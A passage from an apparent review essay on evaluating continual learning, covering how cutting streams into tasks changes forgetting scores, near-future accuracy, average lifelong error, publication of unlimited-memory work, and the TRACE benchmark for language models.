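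| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

A researcher who chose 9-day or 30-day tasks would conclude that this stream causes almost no forgetting and that methods to prevent it are unnecessary. With 44-day tasks, the unprotected network forgets a lot and EWC looks useful. EWC has the highest error of the four methods on the first cut and the lowest on the third. Replay's backward transfer is the best with 9-day tasks (+1.67) but negative with 44-day tasks (−1.95).

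The longest tasks show the most forgetting here, unlike in the four-week example, where longer tasks hid it. This is probably because the cut also affects training. The network trains on each task until its error on held-out data stops improving, so the cut determines which data it sees together and for how long before it moves on to the next task.

Filat and colleagues complicated the comparison further by dividing the quantity to forecast by its largest value in each task's training data. The units of error therefore depend on how the stream is cut into tasks, and the same traffic can have different correct answers in two tasks. Methods tested on the same cut share the same units, so the changes in ranking are better evidence than the changes in error. But the results table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, so a difference of 0.01 between two methods means little.

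Filat and colleagues also propose a check that an experimenter can run before training any model. It measures how much the data differ between neighbouring tasks and between tasks further apart, moves every boundary by up to a day, and measures again. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. By this measure the 44-day cut is the most robust, yet its results differ most from those of the other two. The check can show that a cut is sensitive to small shifts in its boundaries, but a small change doesn't mean that a different task length would lead to the same conclusions.

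The amount of data in each task matters on standard tests too. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports that on permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, less data per task tended to give higher accuracy and better backward transfer.

### Separating the stream, the cut and the learner

Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a reported score mixes the effects of the stream, how it is cut into tasks, and the learner. They predict that if the learner's update rule never uses the cut, a different cut will change forgetting and transfer but not the loss on individual examples. The four-week model behaves this way.

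Many methods use the division of the stream into tasks. EWC and LwF save a reference point at each task boundary, and a network with a separate output layer for each task has to switch layers when the task changes. Korte and colleagues consider replay the strongest case, because the task boundaries determine which examples enter and leave the buffer. This is true of iCaRL but not of reservoir sampling, which doesn't use task boundaries.

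Their experiments use an artificial stream. The weights of a small network, the teacher, move along a fixed path, so its outputs for the same inputs gradually change. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce those outputs. The researchers turned 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced points on the path into tasks, keeping the total at 10,000 training examples. After the student had trained on the whole stream, they measured its error on every task.

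With a finer division, the student did worse on versions of the teacher that differed a lot from the last one and better on versions that resembled it, even if they had come much earlier. Reversing the order of 50 tasks reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling them removed any relation between a task's position and its error. Moving the teacher's weights further over the course of the stream raised the final error.

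These experiments do not isolate the effect of the cut on scoring, because changing the number of tasks also changes the training data. The path is the same, but with five tasks the student learns from only five versions of the teacher, with 2,000 examples of each, while with 50 tasks it learns from 50 versions, with 200 examples of each. The results therefore show that the choice of tasks affects what a network learns, which is a separate problem from the one in the four-week example.

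Korte and colleagues also reviewed 14 benchmarks to see which properties their designers specify. All 14 specify whether the learner receives task labels, though some only implicitly. They are much less clear about how similar the tasks are. On Split CIFAR-100, researchers have used from 2 to 50 classes per task and often group the classes at random for each run, so readers cannot tell how closely the classes in a task resemble one another. Only Continual World, a robotics benchmark, has a numerical measure of how tasks relate. This measure is the transfer between each pair of tasks, and it depends on the agent the designers used to measure it.

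None of the 14 benchmarks varies how abruptly the data change while keeping fixed whether the learner can revisit earlier data. If a method does worse on a gradual single-pass stream than on abrupt tasks with many passes, it is therefore unclear whether the gradual change or the single pass was responsible.

Korte and colleagues ask researchers to report four properties routinely: how broad the data are, what order they come in, how similar their parts are, and how they change. Researchers should state whether each property describes the stream, the tasks or the learner, and also what past data and task labels the learner can access. Reporting the order and the task boundaries takes almost no effort. Similarity is harder to report because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. If the learner doesn't use the division into tasks, a simpler safeguard is to score the same run under several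 different divisions, which requires no further training.

Forgetting can also be measured without tasks. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions about future data when the learner updates. In a small class-incremental test, this measure rose sharply at the task boundary. The paper separates forgetting from performance because a learner can lose knowledge without any immediate effect on its accuracy. The measure is therefore useful for studying how learning works, but it cannot show whether the lost knowledge would have been useful.

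### When copying the last label is enough

Online accuracy scores each example as it arrives, so the stream doesn't have to be divided into tasks. But neighbouring examples in a real stream often have the same label, so a classifier can raise its score by repeating recent labels. Hammoud and colleagues built a "blind" classifier in 2023 that does this without using the images.

This classifier was right 50% of the time on CGLM, a landmark stream with 10,788 classes. On CLOC, it was right 17% of the time by predicting the most common of the last ten labels. Plain replay with 10,000 stored images reached only 18.1% on CLOC in the real-time test by Ghunaim and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair to replay, which had to predict 128 photographs at once, while the blind classifier could use the label of the previous photograph.

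Neural networks can benefit from the same runs of labels without anyone intending it. Hammoud and colleagues compared networks that trained on the most recent photographs with one that trained on a uniform sample of all past photographs. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training data | CGLM, online | CGLM, past data | CLOC, online | CLOC, past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent photographs, last layer only | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
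| Recent photographs, whole network | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Uniform sample, whole network | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

The first network also had different pre-training, but the second and third differ only in which photographs they trained on. On CGLM, training on recent photographs more than doubles online accuracy but leaves the network with very low accuracy on past data.

The proposed correction, near-future accuracy, tests the model on an example further ahead in the stream:

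$$a_t=\mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x_{t+1+S})=y_{t+1+S}\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is the model after training on example $t$, and $S$ is the number of examples that the test skips. With $S=0$, this is ordinary online accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues choose the smallest $S$ at which the blind classifier does about as badly as random guessing. A larger $S$ would give the data more time to drift, which would make the test harder for a different reason. They used an $S$ of 256 photographs on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC.

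With this correction, the networks that trained on recent photographs lost about 70 points on CGLM, while uniform sampling scored about the same as before and now ranked first. Methods that were more accurate on old photographs also tended to be more accurate on near-future ones. This makes sense for landmarks, since an old photograph of the Eiffel Tower still helps a model recognize it. On a stream where old answers become wrong, the two scores might diverge again.

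Runs of the same label are sometimes a real feature of the stream. If a user uploads ten holiday photographs and labels the first one, a system that applies the label to the other nine is probably right, and useful. Whether the test should count this as success depends on when the labels arrive. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of surgery, after which doctors may need to check patients for weeks before they can label a case as a recovery or a complication.

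They delayed the labels on CLOC by a fixed number of steps, with 128 photographs per step. Online accuracy for plain replay fell from 20.2% with no delay to 15.8% with a delay of ten steps and 11.7% with 100. More computation recovered only part of the loss. They also tried 12 existing ways to learn from the newest photographs before their labels arrived, but none beat plain replay on the delayed labels with the same amount of computation. A simpler method, replaying the stored examples that most resemble the newest unlabelled photographs, worked better and in some settings made up for the whole delay.

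For a learner that ignores unlabelled photographs, measuring near-future accuracy is almost the same test as delaying every label. A shift of 16,384 photographs corresponds to a delay of 128 steps of the size that Csaba and colleagues used on CLOC. Experimenters could therefore choose the delay to match the intended use, which might be a second for a click on an advertisement and a month for a medical outcome. This is easier to justify than choosing a shift to defeat one particular shortcut.

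### Is remembering everything the right goal?

Online accuracy gives no credit for knowledge that the stream never calls for again, whatever the delay. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, defend this feature. They propose that a learner should maximize its average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation per step. The reward could be accuracy or a negative error. Lanzillota and colleagues write the same objective as an error to minimize and call it average lifelong error:

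$$\text{ALE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_n,o_{n+1})\right]\quad\text{subject to a compute budget}$$

where $f_n$ is the model at step $n$, $o_{n+1}$ is the next observation, and $\ell$ is the loss. The formula contains no tasks and no separate term for forgetting.

An agent has to choose between keeping old knowledge and adapting to new data only because its computation and memory are limited. Kumar and colleagues describe a network that forecasts electricity prices in a place with two seasons. A large network can learn both seasonal patterns and eventually stop learning. A small network with room for only one pattern does best to relearn the new season's pattern each time the season changes.

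They tested these ideas on a version of permuted MNIST in which every other task used the first permutation and each of the other permutations appeared only once. They also shuffled the labels in each task, so that learning one permutation would help as little as possible with the next. An agent with a buffer for a million examples remembered a non-recurring task much better than one with a buffer for 1,000, but their average online accuracies were similar.

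A third agent erased its network and its buffer after every task. When tasks lasted 2,000 steps, it did worse than an agent that kept everything, because it spent a large part of each task relearning. When tasks lasted 20,000 steps, it did only slightly worse. With the longer tasks and much smaller networks, it did better than the agent that kept everything. Without these resets, the smallest network became less and less able to learn new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity.

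The experiment favoured forgetting in two ways. The shuffled labels made most old knowledge useless by design. Each task also had only 400 different images, which the agent saw 80 times each in the shorter version, so much of the online accuracy came from images it had already trained on. The results show clearly that an agent can earn high average reward despite poor retention, but they don't show how often this happens in realistic streams.

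Averaging over an unlimited future ignores early failures. An agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps and well ever after gets the same score as one that performs well from the start. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect it to matter less when the environment keeps changing, because a slow learner then performs poorly after each change. Any real experiment also has to stop, so the objective becomes an ordinary average over a finite stream.

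### How long a task must last before memory hurts

Lanzillota and colleagues use average lifelong error to compare their two learners: the joint one, which trains on all tasks so far, and the independent one, which restarts with each task. Transfer efficiency is the average error of the independent learner on a task minus that of the joint learner, so it is positive when memory helps. It splits into two parts:

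$$\text{TE}_k=-I_k+\left(\delta_k^{\text{ind}}-\delta_k^{\text{joint}}\right)$$

The instability $I_k$ is how much worse the joint learner does than the other learner on task $k$ once both have settled. It is positive if old tasks pull the joint learner away from the best answer for the current task. The transient error $\delta_k$ is the average extra error a learner makes during the task before it settles.

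The instability does not depend on how long the task lasts. The transient error does, because a longer task spreads the cost of a bad start over more steps. If all tasks last $N$ steps and $\Delta=N\delta$ is the total transient error in a task, memory stops helping on average at

$$N^*=\frac{\bar\Delta^{\text{ind}}-\bar\Delta^{\text{joint}}}{\bar I}$$

where the bars denote averages over tasks. This is the critical task duration. It exists only if the average instability is positive and the total transient error grows more slowly than the length of the task.

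For example, suppose the learner has to predict a single number and pays the squared error at each step. The correct number alternates between 9 in one task and 11 in the next. A learner that trains on both tasks equally stays at 10 and loses $1^2=1$ at every step. A learner that restarts at 0 and closes a tenth of the gap at each step has a gap of $9\times0.9^n$ after $n$ steps when the target is 9. Its total loss is

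$$81\,(1+0.81+0.81^2+\dots)=\frac{81}{0.19}\approx426$$

For a target of 11, the total is $121/0.19\approx637$ and the average is about 532 per task. Because the instability is 1 and the joint learner has no transient error, the critical task duration is also about 532 steps. Memory helps in tasks shorter than this and hurts in longer ones.

This comparison is sensitive to what the alternatives are. A learner that neither stores old data nor resets would start each task near the previous target, only 2 away from the new one. Another might store both numbers separately and switch to the right one after a single example. The table shows the average total loss per task once the alternation is under way:

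| Learner | 10 steps per task | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Restarts at 0 | 467 | 532 | 532 |
| Continues from where it was | 10.2 | 21 | 21 |
| Stores 9 and 11, then switches | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Continuing to train without any protection against forgetting already matches the learner that stays at 10 when tasks last about ten steps. But the learner with the best memory scores best at every task length. Averaging two conflicting answers hurts performance in long tasks, and a learner can remember both answers without averaging them. Lanzillota and colleagues treat continued training as a variant with the same instability as the independent learner and a different transient error. They leave an experimental comparison with continued training to future work, which is a significant gap because a full reset is rarely the most natural alternative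 to replay.

The critical duration also depends on how the stream is cut into tasks, although average lifelong error does not. Suppose the target is always 9 for 1,000 steps. If those steps count as one task, the restarting learner has a total loss of 426 and beats the learner that stays at 10, which has a total loss of 1,000. If an experimenter cuts the same steps into four tasks, the restarting learner starts again four times and its total loss rises to about 1,705, so the learner that stays at 10 wins.

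### Tests on photographs and robots

Lanzillota and colleagues compared joint and independent learning on three benchmarks. The figures are average accuracy during the stream or, for the robot tasks, the average success rate, in per cent:

| Stream | Steps per task | Independent | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, photographs from 2004 to 2014 | 3,000 | 46.5 | 68.1 |
| Five unrelated image datasets | 3,000 | 47.0 | 43.0 |
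| Ten simulated robot-arm tasks | 500 | 51.4 | 27.4 |

Old photographs helped greatly on CLEAR, where the classes stay the same and their appearance changes slowly. On the five unrelated datasets, joint learning did slightly worse, partly because it divides its training among all the datasets so far. By the last dataset, only about a fifth of its training examples come from the one it is scored on. The robot results suggest the same, but they vary by more than 30 points either side of each average.

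Longer tasks reduced the benefit of memory on CLEAR, as the theory predicts. The joint learner's lead fell from 21.6 points with 3,000 steps per task to about 9 points with 12,000, mostly because the independent learner had more time to catch up. The estimated instability was very close to zero at 12,000 steps, so the theory predicts that the lead will keep shrinking but never become a deficit. On the other two benchmarks, memory was already harmful at the shortest duration tested. None of the three benchmarks therefore showed memory go from helpful to harmful as tasks got longer.

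A more controlled experiment altered CIFAR-10 from task to task, either by scrambling pixels in the middle of each image or by giving a share of the images random labels. Larger alterations lowered transfer efficiency by a roughly constant amount at every task length, and the remaining benefit shrank in proportion to $1/N$. The formula predicts both results, since it treats instability as a fixed penalty and a head start as mattering less over time. This supports the formula for neural networks, although most of the detailed mathematics covers only quadratic losses, as in the two-target example.

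For that simpler case, Lanzillota and colleagues also calculated how many recent tasks a learner should train on. If the best answers stay within a fixed region, it should use all past tasks. If they move steadily in one direction, it should use only the current one. If they move randomly, it should use a limited window of recent tasks, whose size depends on task length. In one simulation, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted ten, two when it lasted 100 and one when it lasted 1,000. A fixed replay policy could therefore look excellent or poor depending on the task length the experimenter chose.

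### Knowledge that a learner must keep

Average error is a poor guide when rare mistakes do serious harm. If a dangerous fault appears once in 100,000 examples, a monitoring system that always misses it loses only 0.001 percentage points of average accuracy. If compute is tightly limited, the system would score better by forgetting the fault to make room for something more common. One remedy is to give a missed fault a much larger loss, which the objective of Kumar and colleagues allows. Someone then has to decide how much larger, and a learner may still forget the fault if it becomes rare enough.

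Other uses require the learner to retain old knowledge even if the stream rarely tests it. A bank reviewing an old contract may have to apply the rules that were in force when the customer signed it, even if nearly all its current work falls under newer rules. Lanzillota and colleagues make claims only about current performance, but they note that fairness or worst-case performance may also call for a different objective.

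Such requirements fit better as a condition than as part of an average. Let $R$ be a set of cases that the learner must handle correctly at all times, and let $L_j(f_n)$ be the model's error on case $j$ at step $n$. The experimenter could then look for the learner with the lowest average lifelong error among those that satisfy

$$L_j(f_n)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every case } j \text{ in } R \text{ and every step } n \text{ after the learner has met it}$$

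This is the objective of Kumar and colleagues when $R$ is empty, and it requires perfect retention, which Knoblauch and colleagues showed to be hard, when $R$ contains every past example. Most applications probably lie between these extremes, and the test's designer must specify which cases belong in $R$ before the stream begins. If the law requires the original record, an ordinary database can store the cases, and the network doesn't need to remember them.

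## Is work on arbitrary streams without memory limits harder to publish, and why?

Verwimp and colleagues counted 77 conference papers, and only three of them let the learner keep all its data. This may be because work on arbitrary streams without a storage limit is harder to publish. Nobody appears to have tested this claim, which can mean at least three things.

Referees might reject papers on arbitrary streams without memory limits more often than comparable papers that use a class-incremental test with a small memory. Better refereeing would help only if this is the problem. Researchers might write fewer such papers, regardless of how referees would have judged them. Or the papers might be published but not count as progress in continual learning, because later work leaves them out of its comparisons or because they are officially classified under another field.

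The claim also combines two features, arbitrary streams and no memory limit, that often appear separately. Cho and colleagues relaxed the storage limit but kept the usual groups of classes, while Hemati and colleagues let classes recur but kept small replay buffers. Few papers drop both restrictions, so most of the evidence concerns papers that drop only one.

### Why a count of accepted papers cannot settle it

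Suppose three such papers appear at a conference. Referees might have accepted 75% of four submissions or 10% of 30, and the conference programme would look the same because it omits rejected papers. If the conference accepts a quarter of all submissions, three papers are what one would expect from 12 submissions with no bias either way. Verwimp and colleagues counted only accepted papers, so their count cannot be used to distinguish between hostile referees and a lack of submissions.

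Even the acceptance rate could be misleading. For example, 20 research groups might each have a paper of this kind, of which referees would accept only the best five. If the groups foresee this and only the best six papers are submitted, the acceptance rate is 83%, although referees would have rejected three quarters of the 20 papers. A low acceptance rate could also mean that the papers were weak. Showing bias would require comparing papers of similar quality.

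Published reviews have a similar gap. NeurIPS posted its 2019 and 2020 reviews alongside the accepted papers, so they show objections that didn't prevent acceptance. An objection that regularly led to rejection might rarely appear in them. ICLR, another major machine learning conference, also leaves many rejected submissions online with their reviews, which would allow a better count.

### What major conferences have accepted

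Work on arbitrary streams without memory limits can get into major conferences, though it may still be harder to publish. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) proposed replay buffers "for all past events" in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2024), in *TiC-CLIP*, built time-ordered streams of pictures and captions to study how to keep CLIP models up to date. The largest stream has 12.7 billion pairs from 2014 to 2022.

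| Work | Venue | Stream | Old data available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and colleagues | NeurIPS 2019 | Mostly three simulated tasks in a repeating cycle | All, or a limited sample |
| Buzzega and colleagues | NeurIPS 2020 | Mostly groups of classes, plus MNIST-360 | A fixed buffer |
| Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues | CVPR 2023 | Groups of classes, random order and time order | All |
| Ghunaim and colleagues | CVPR 2023 | Photographs in time order | A fixed buffer |
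| Hemati and colleagues | CoLLAs 2023 | Recurring classes | A fixed buffer |
| Garg and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | Pictures and captions in time order | Old data for replay |
| Cho and colleagues | ICLR 2026 | Groups of classes | From a few images per class to all |

The two CVPR papers on the list share five authors, so they are not independent evidence that the field is open to this kind of work. Hemati and colleagues published at CoLLAs, a specialist conference on lifelong learning, and there is no public record of whether they tried elsewhere first. Only the paper by Rolnick and colleagues and the landmark experiments by Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues clearly combine full storage with a stream in which old material can return.

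### How referees reacted to simple replay

The NeurIPS reviews of *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2019) are unusually relevant because the paper, by Rolnick and colleagues, combined recurring tasks, a memory that could hold everything, and a method that doesn't need to know where one task ends and the next begins. The method trains an agent on a mixture of new and stored experience, with extra penalties that keep its behaviour on stored situations close to what it was.

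The most common complaint was a lack of novelty. One of the five referees called the work "not groundbreaking" but liked the analysis and voted to accept the paper. Another found the advance "somewhat incremental". A third, who recommended a weak reject, wrote that the idea was not new and the conclusions were "not surprising in any way". A fourth considered the paper both original and significant. The NeurIPS meta-review, which summarizes the case for the decision, described the paper as having "moderate novelty", and the conference accepted it.

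The referee justified the weak reject by saying that the experiments left questions unanswered. Because the idea was familiar, the referee wrote, the paper's value depended mainly on its experiments. The referee asked how performance depends on memory size, and what would happen with more tasks, with tasks that never return, and with an agent that spends much longer on some tasks than on others. These are sensible questions, and any paper on an unusual stream will face many of them.

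The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of dark experience replay (DER) raised the novelty objection too. The earlier method FDR uses a similar penalty but records the network's outputs only when a task ends, whereas DER records them throughout training. One reviewer dismissed this difference as "simply a choice of the experimental setting". Buzzega and colleagues replied that it raised accuracy by up to 64 points on Split CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet, but the reviewer was not convinced that DER was a new method.

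That exchange suggests how work on general streams could be at a disadvantage. The change that lets a method work without task boundaries may be small, and a referee who looks mainly for new formulas may give it little credit. But the other referees were more generous. One wrote that DER would be a useful baseline even if every component already existed, and the meta-review for Buzzega and colleagues called the method "simple yet highly effective". GDumb, an even simpler method, was accepted for an oral presentation at ECCV 2020.

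A researcher who finds that plain replay works best has a useful result but no new method to offer. A referee could raise this novelty objection to work on Split CIFAR-100 too, but it would affect work on arbitrary streams more if simple methods win there more often, as they did in the experiments with a compute budget.

Cho and colleagues reported that plain replay beat more elaborate methods once memory was plentiful, and then proposed an improvement called weight space consolidation. It resets the weights that contribute least to learning to their pre-trained values, so that the network can adapt again, and keeps a running average of the weights for stability. They report better accuracy than leading methods with a third to a quarter of the computation. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues relied on a large comparison of existing methods instead of proposing a new one, and CVPR accepted that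 as well.

### Do referees consider task boundaries a real restriction?

One NeurIPS referee of the paper by Rolnick and colleagues doubted whether it mattered that the method worked without task boundaries, since "these boundaries are available for most tasks". A referee who believes this has little reason to value a test on an arbitrary stream. The meta-reviewer disagreed and called working without boundaries an advantage over more complex methods such as EWC. When referees are this divided, a paper's chances may depend on which ones it gets.

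Two referees of the DER paper wanted less restricted tests than it offered. One regretted that the only fully general stream was MNIST-360 and asked for results on standard datasets without task boundaries. The other pointed out that a learner can't make many passes over each task if it doesn't know where the tasks end, and suggested a single pass.

Buzzega and colleagues ran the single-pass test for their reply. The accuracy of joint training fell from 92.2% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.0% to 19.4% on Tiny ImageNet. They cited the drop as a reason to keep many passes, since with only one, poor learning could be mistaken for forgetting. The referee who had asked for more general tests accepted the reply. On this point, at least, the researchers were defending the standard protocol against referees who wanted them to depart from it.

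In the same reviews, one referee objected to the class-incremental results for EWC, synaptic intelligence, LwF and FDR, because these methods need to know when a task ends and the referee believed that the test withheld this information. The researchers replied that they always gave the task boundaries to methods that needed them, but the referee still considered the comparison misleading. The dispute concerned a standard test and had nothing to do with storage, so it is little evidence of how referees treat work on arbitrary streams.

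It does, however, point to a problem that would be worse on a stream without boundaries. To run a boundary-based method on such a stream, a researcher has to invent boundaries. On their streams of dated photographs, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues treated every incoming batch as a new task for RWalk, the weight penalty that resembles EWC. A referee could fairly object that nobody designed RWalk for tasks of 128 photographs. If the researchers had left it out, the referee could have complained about a missing baseline.

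### Missing baselines and missing numbers

Many existing methods choose which examples to store in a buffer, so they don't apply when the learner keeps all its data. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues list nine such methods, including iCaRL's herding and GDumb's greedy sampler, and explain that these "do not apply to our setting". They add that methods such as MIR require a lot of computation when the memory holds millions of images. A researcher therefore has fewer methods to compare against, and outperforming them looks less impressive.

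Some published methods can still be compared when memory is unlimited. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues compared Adaptive Continual Memory with five published methods on the CLOC stream and with the best two of them on landmarks, as well as with several methods that use fixed features. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues also had many methods to test, because distillation and corrections to the output layer don't depend on a small buffer. Removing the memory limit therefore reduces the available comparisons mainly in the literature on choosing what to store.

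A second difficulty is that results on a new stream can't be compared with those in existing tables, which referees use to check a paper's figures. One of DER's referees tried to check the paper's 49.02% for iCaRL against the original iCaRL paper and could not match it. The referee asked for the original and reproduced figures of every method side by side, because others would probably cite the results and needed to be able to trust them. On a new stream, a referee has to rely on the researchers' own implementation of every competing method.

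The researchers replied that the results differed because the original experiment used CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-32, while theirs used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. The referee had also averaged the accuracies over all stages, while the paper reported only the final one. Both experiments were class-incremental tests on "CIFAR", but their numbers were not comparable. The standard format therefore doesn't guarantee comparable results, although a researcher can at least repeat the original set-up to check whether an implementation is correct.

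Arbitrary streams also cannot have a single agreed example, because the term covers every possible sequence, so researchers have to pick one and defend the choice. A referee asked Rolnick and colleagues why they had picked their three tasks, and even after their response remained concerned about "the arbitrariness of some choices". Dividing CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes is arbitrary too, but it is a convention, so researchers seldom have to justify it.

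Papers can also earn credit for introducing new streams. A referee who was otherwise critical of DER suggested that MNIST-360 might be a better benchmark than permuted MNIST, and Garg and colleagues made new benchmarks a main contribution of their paper.

### Would a referee call the problem trivial?

Some researchers argue that memory should be kept small to distinguish continual learning from multi-task learning, where the learner has all the data for every task at every step. A referee who agrees might decide that a paper without a storage limit addresses a different problem, however good its experiments are.

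None of the NeurIPS referees who reviewed Rolnick and colleagues' paper raised this objection, although the method could keep all past experience. One asked "in what limits of memory" keeping data is a sufficient solution, and wanted a more detailed study of memory size. The paper had partly answered this question, as it reported that when storage was limited, discarding old experience at random worked almost as well as keeping all of it. This may have made the paper easier to accept for a referee who cares about storage, since its main result did not depend on unlimited storage.

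These reviews do not raise the triviality objection, but this is only weak evidence that the objection is rare, because the paper was accepted. It may be common in reviews of rejected papers, or researchers may expect it but seldom encounter it. It would also be a poor reason for rejection when computation is limited.

### A paper that remained a preprint

*Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* fits the claim best, because it removes the storage limit and uses photographs in time order. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 16 May 2023 and last revised it on 2 November that year. In February 2025, 21 months after it was posted, Prabhu's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Continual Deep Learning With Computational Cost Considerations*, still listed it only as an arXiv paper.

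The same list gives ECCV 2020 for GDumb, CVPR 2023 for the study of compute budgets and ICCV 2023 for the work on near-future accuracy. It marks two other papers as under review. The paper without a storage limit stands out, but the list doesn't show whether its authors submitted it anywhere. They may have been rejected or decided not to pursue publication.

If referees did reject the preprint, they could have had reasons unrelated to storage. Adaptive Continual Memory combines two existing components and does not address how to learn new features. The CVPR paper on compute budgets also lets learners keep all their data and shares three authors with the preprint, so its acceptance suggests that unlimited storage alone did not make a paper unpublishable.

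Prabhu's thesis also contains a rare first-person remark on the matter. The acknowledgements describe the research system as "a pseudo-random entity" that accepts or rejects Prabhu's ideas "as it does to everyone else". This remark concerns luck and does not suggest that referees were biased against a particular subject. However, acknowledgements are not a usual place for detailed complaints, and one researcher's experience could not establish a pattern.

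### Fewer papers, or papers that do not count?

Few papers on arbitrary streams may be published because few are submitted, even if referees have no bias against them. A class-incremental test takes little work to set up, whereas a realistic stream may need millions of dated examples, new versions of the competing methods and much more computation. A convincing comparison also requires training each method several times. A doctoral student with one graphics processor therefore has good reason to choose Split CIFAR-100, even if every referee would welcome work on realistic streams.

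The two CVPR papers share authors, which is consistent with this explanation because a few well-equipped groups may be doing much of the work. It is also consistent with referees holding such work to a higher standard that only experienced groups meet. Fear of rejection could also reduce submissions, because researchers may drop projects they expect referees to reject. A survey could ask researchers which projects they dropped and why, but nobody seems to have done one.

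There is somewhat better evidence that relevant work goes uncounted. Verwimp and colleagues counted only papers with certain words in their titles. They describe several problems that need continual learning but "might seem unrelated" to it at first, such as correcting a model's mistakes, personalizing it or retraining it faster. Papers on these problems may have none of those words in their titles.

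One of their examples is a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017. Lazaridou and colleagues updated it on later articles, which contained 287 new words, such as "Covid-19". Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell by 10% on the new articles but rose by 5% on the older ones. The news had no natural classes or task boundaries, but the model both adapted and forgot, so this is clearly continual learning even if it is published under another heading.

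Definitions can exclude work in the same way. For example, the survey by Wang and colleagues assumes disjoint classes even for "task-free" learning. Mitchell and colleagues observe that many methods are compared only on incremental classification, which they say encourages researchers to overfit to this set-up or even to design methods for it. If later papers choose their baselines from those comparisons, a method for another kind of stream may be published and still be overlooked.

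But this work is not completely neglected. Cho and colleagues include a table showing which earlier papers considered limited memory, abundant memory or limited computation, and they credit Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues with all three. Researchers who question the storage limit therefore do cite and build on one another's work. It is less clear whether this work is considered in the much larger number of papers that propose new class-incremental methods. One way to check would be to count how many of those papers report results under a compute budget, but no one appears to have done so.

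### How benchmarks steer a field

Studies of machine learning in general make it plausible that a standard test can shape a field without anyone rejecting the alternatives. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that the ranking of methods can change considerably with the choice of tasks in a benchmark, so a method may become popular partly because it suits the tests a community happens to use. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that research communities increasingly concentrated on a small number of datasets, many of them from a few elite institutions.

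Similar incentives apply in continual learning, though neither study is about that field. A researcher who uses the common test can compare a new method with published results, and a referee can quickly see whether it scores higher. Each such paper adds another result for comparison, which makes the test more attractive to the next researcher. The habit can persist even if everyone would prefer a different test, because whoever switches first has to do the extra work.

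Shared tests also prevent a serious problem. Suppose a new method is no better than plain replay, so that on any given stream it has an even chance of coming out ahead. On one test that everybody uses, it wins half the time. If its inventor can try ten independent streams and report only the most favourable, the chance of at least one win is

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}\approx 99.9\%$$

Referees therefore have good reason to be wary when researchers introduce a method and a new stream in the same paper. A wider choice of streams leaves more room for this kind of selection, and arbitrary streams offer the widest choice. A common set of varied streams, fixed before anyone develops a method for them, would limit such selection without making the whole field depend on a single protocol.

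## Do tests of language models and agents escape these conventions?

A large language model is trained on much of the internet before a test of continual learning begins, and its developer usually doesn't disclose the exact training data. Experimenters therefore can't replay that data to the model, and checking whether it overlaps with the test data is harder than for a model pre-trained on ImageNet. *CLDyB* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes such overlap as a growing concern for pre-trained models.

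A language model can also learn without changing its weights. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) distinguishes three places where a system can keep what it learns: its weights, its context (the text the model reads before it answers), and an external memory such as a file of notes. Adding a note doesn't overwrite the weights, but the model has to find the note again and use computation to read it.

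When the weights do change, computation again limits training more than storage does, because retraining a large language model from scratch is prohibitively expensive, as *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) notes.

### TRACE: a sequence of datasets again

Early tests kept the older format. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chat models on eight datasets in turn, with 5,000 examples from each. The models learned to classify Chinese social media posts and statements about monetary policy, summarize council meetings, complete Python code, answer science questions, solve two kinds of arithmetic problem and simplify German news articles. Wang and colleagues looked for datasets that most models had not trained on, because a common training collection already included the text datasets from earlier tests.

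TRACE also measures damage to abilities that the model had before the stream began. For $M$ general tests, the change after task $t$ is

$$\Delta_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(R_{t,i}-R_{0,i}\right)$$

where $R_{0,i}$ is the original model's score on test $i$. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 fell from 28.8% to 2% on a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary forgetting score would have missed this, because those problems were not among the eight tasks.

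Results on the eight tasks for the smaller Llama 2 model, in per cent, were:

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer | Average just after learning each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six examples in the prompt, no training | 38.9 | – | – |
| Training all weights | 48.7 | −8.3 | 57.0 |
| LoRA | 12.7 | −45.7 | 58.4 |
| Replay of 10% of old data | 55.5 | +2.6 | 52.9 |

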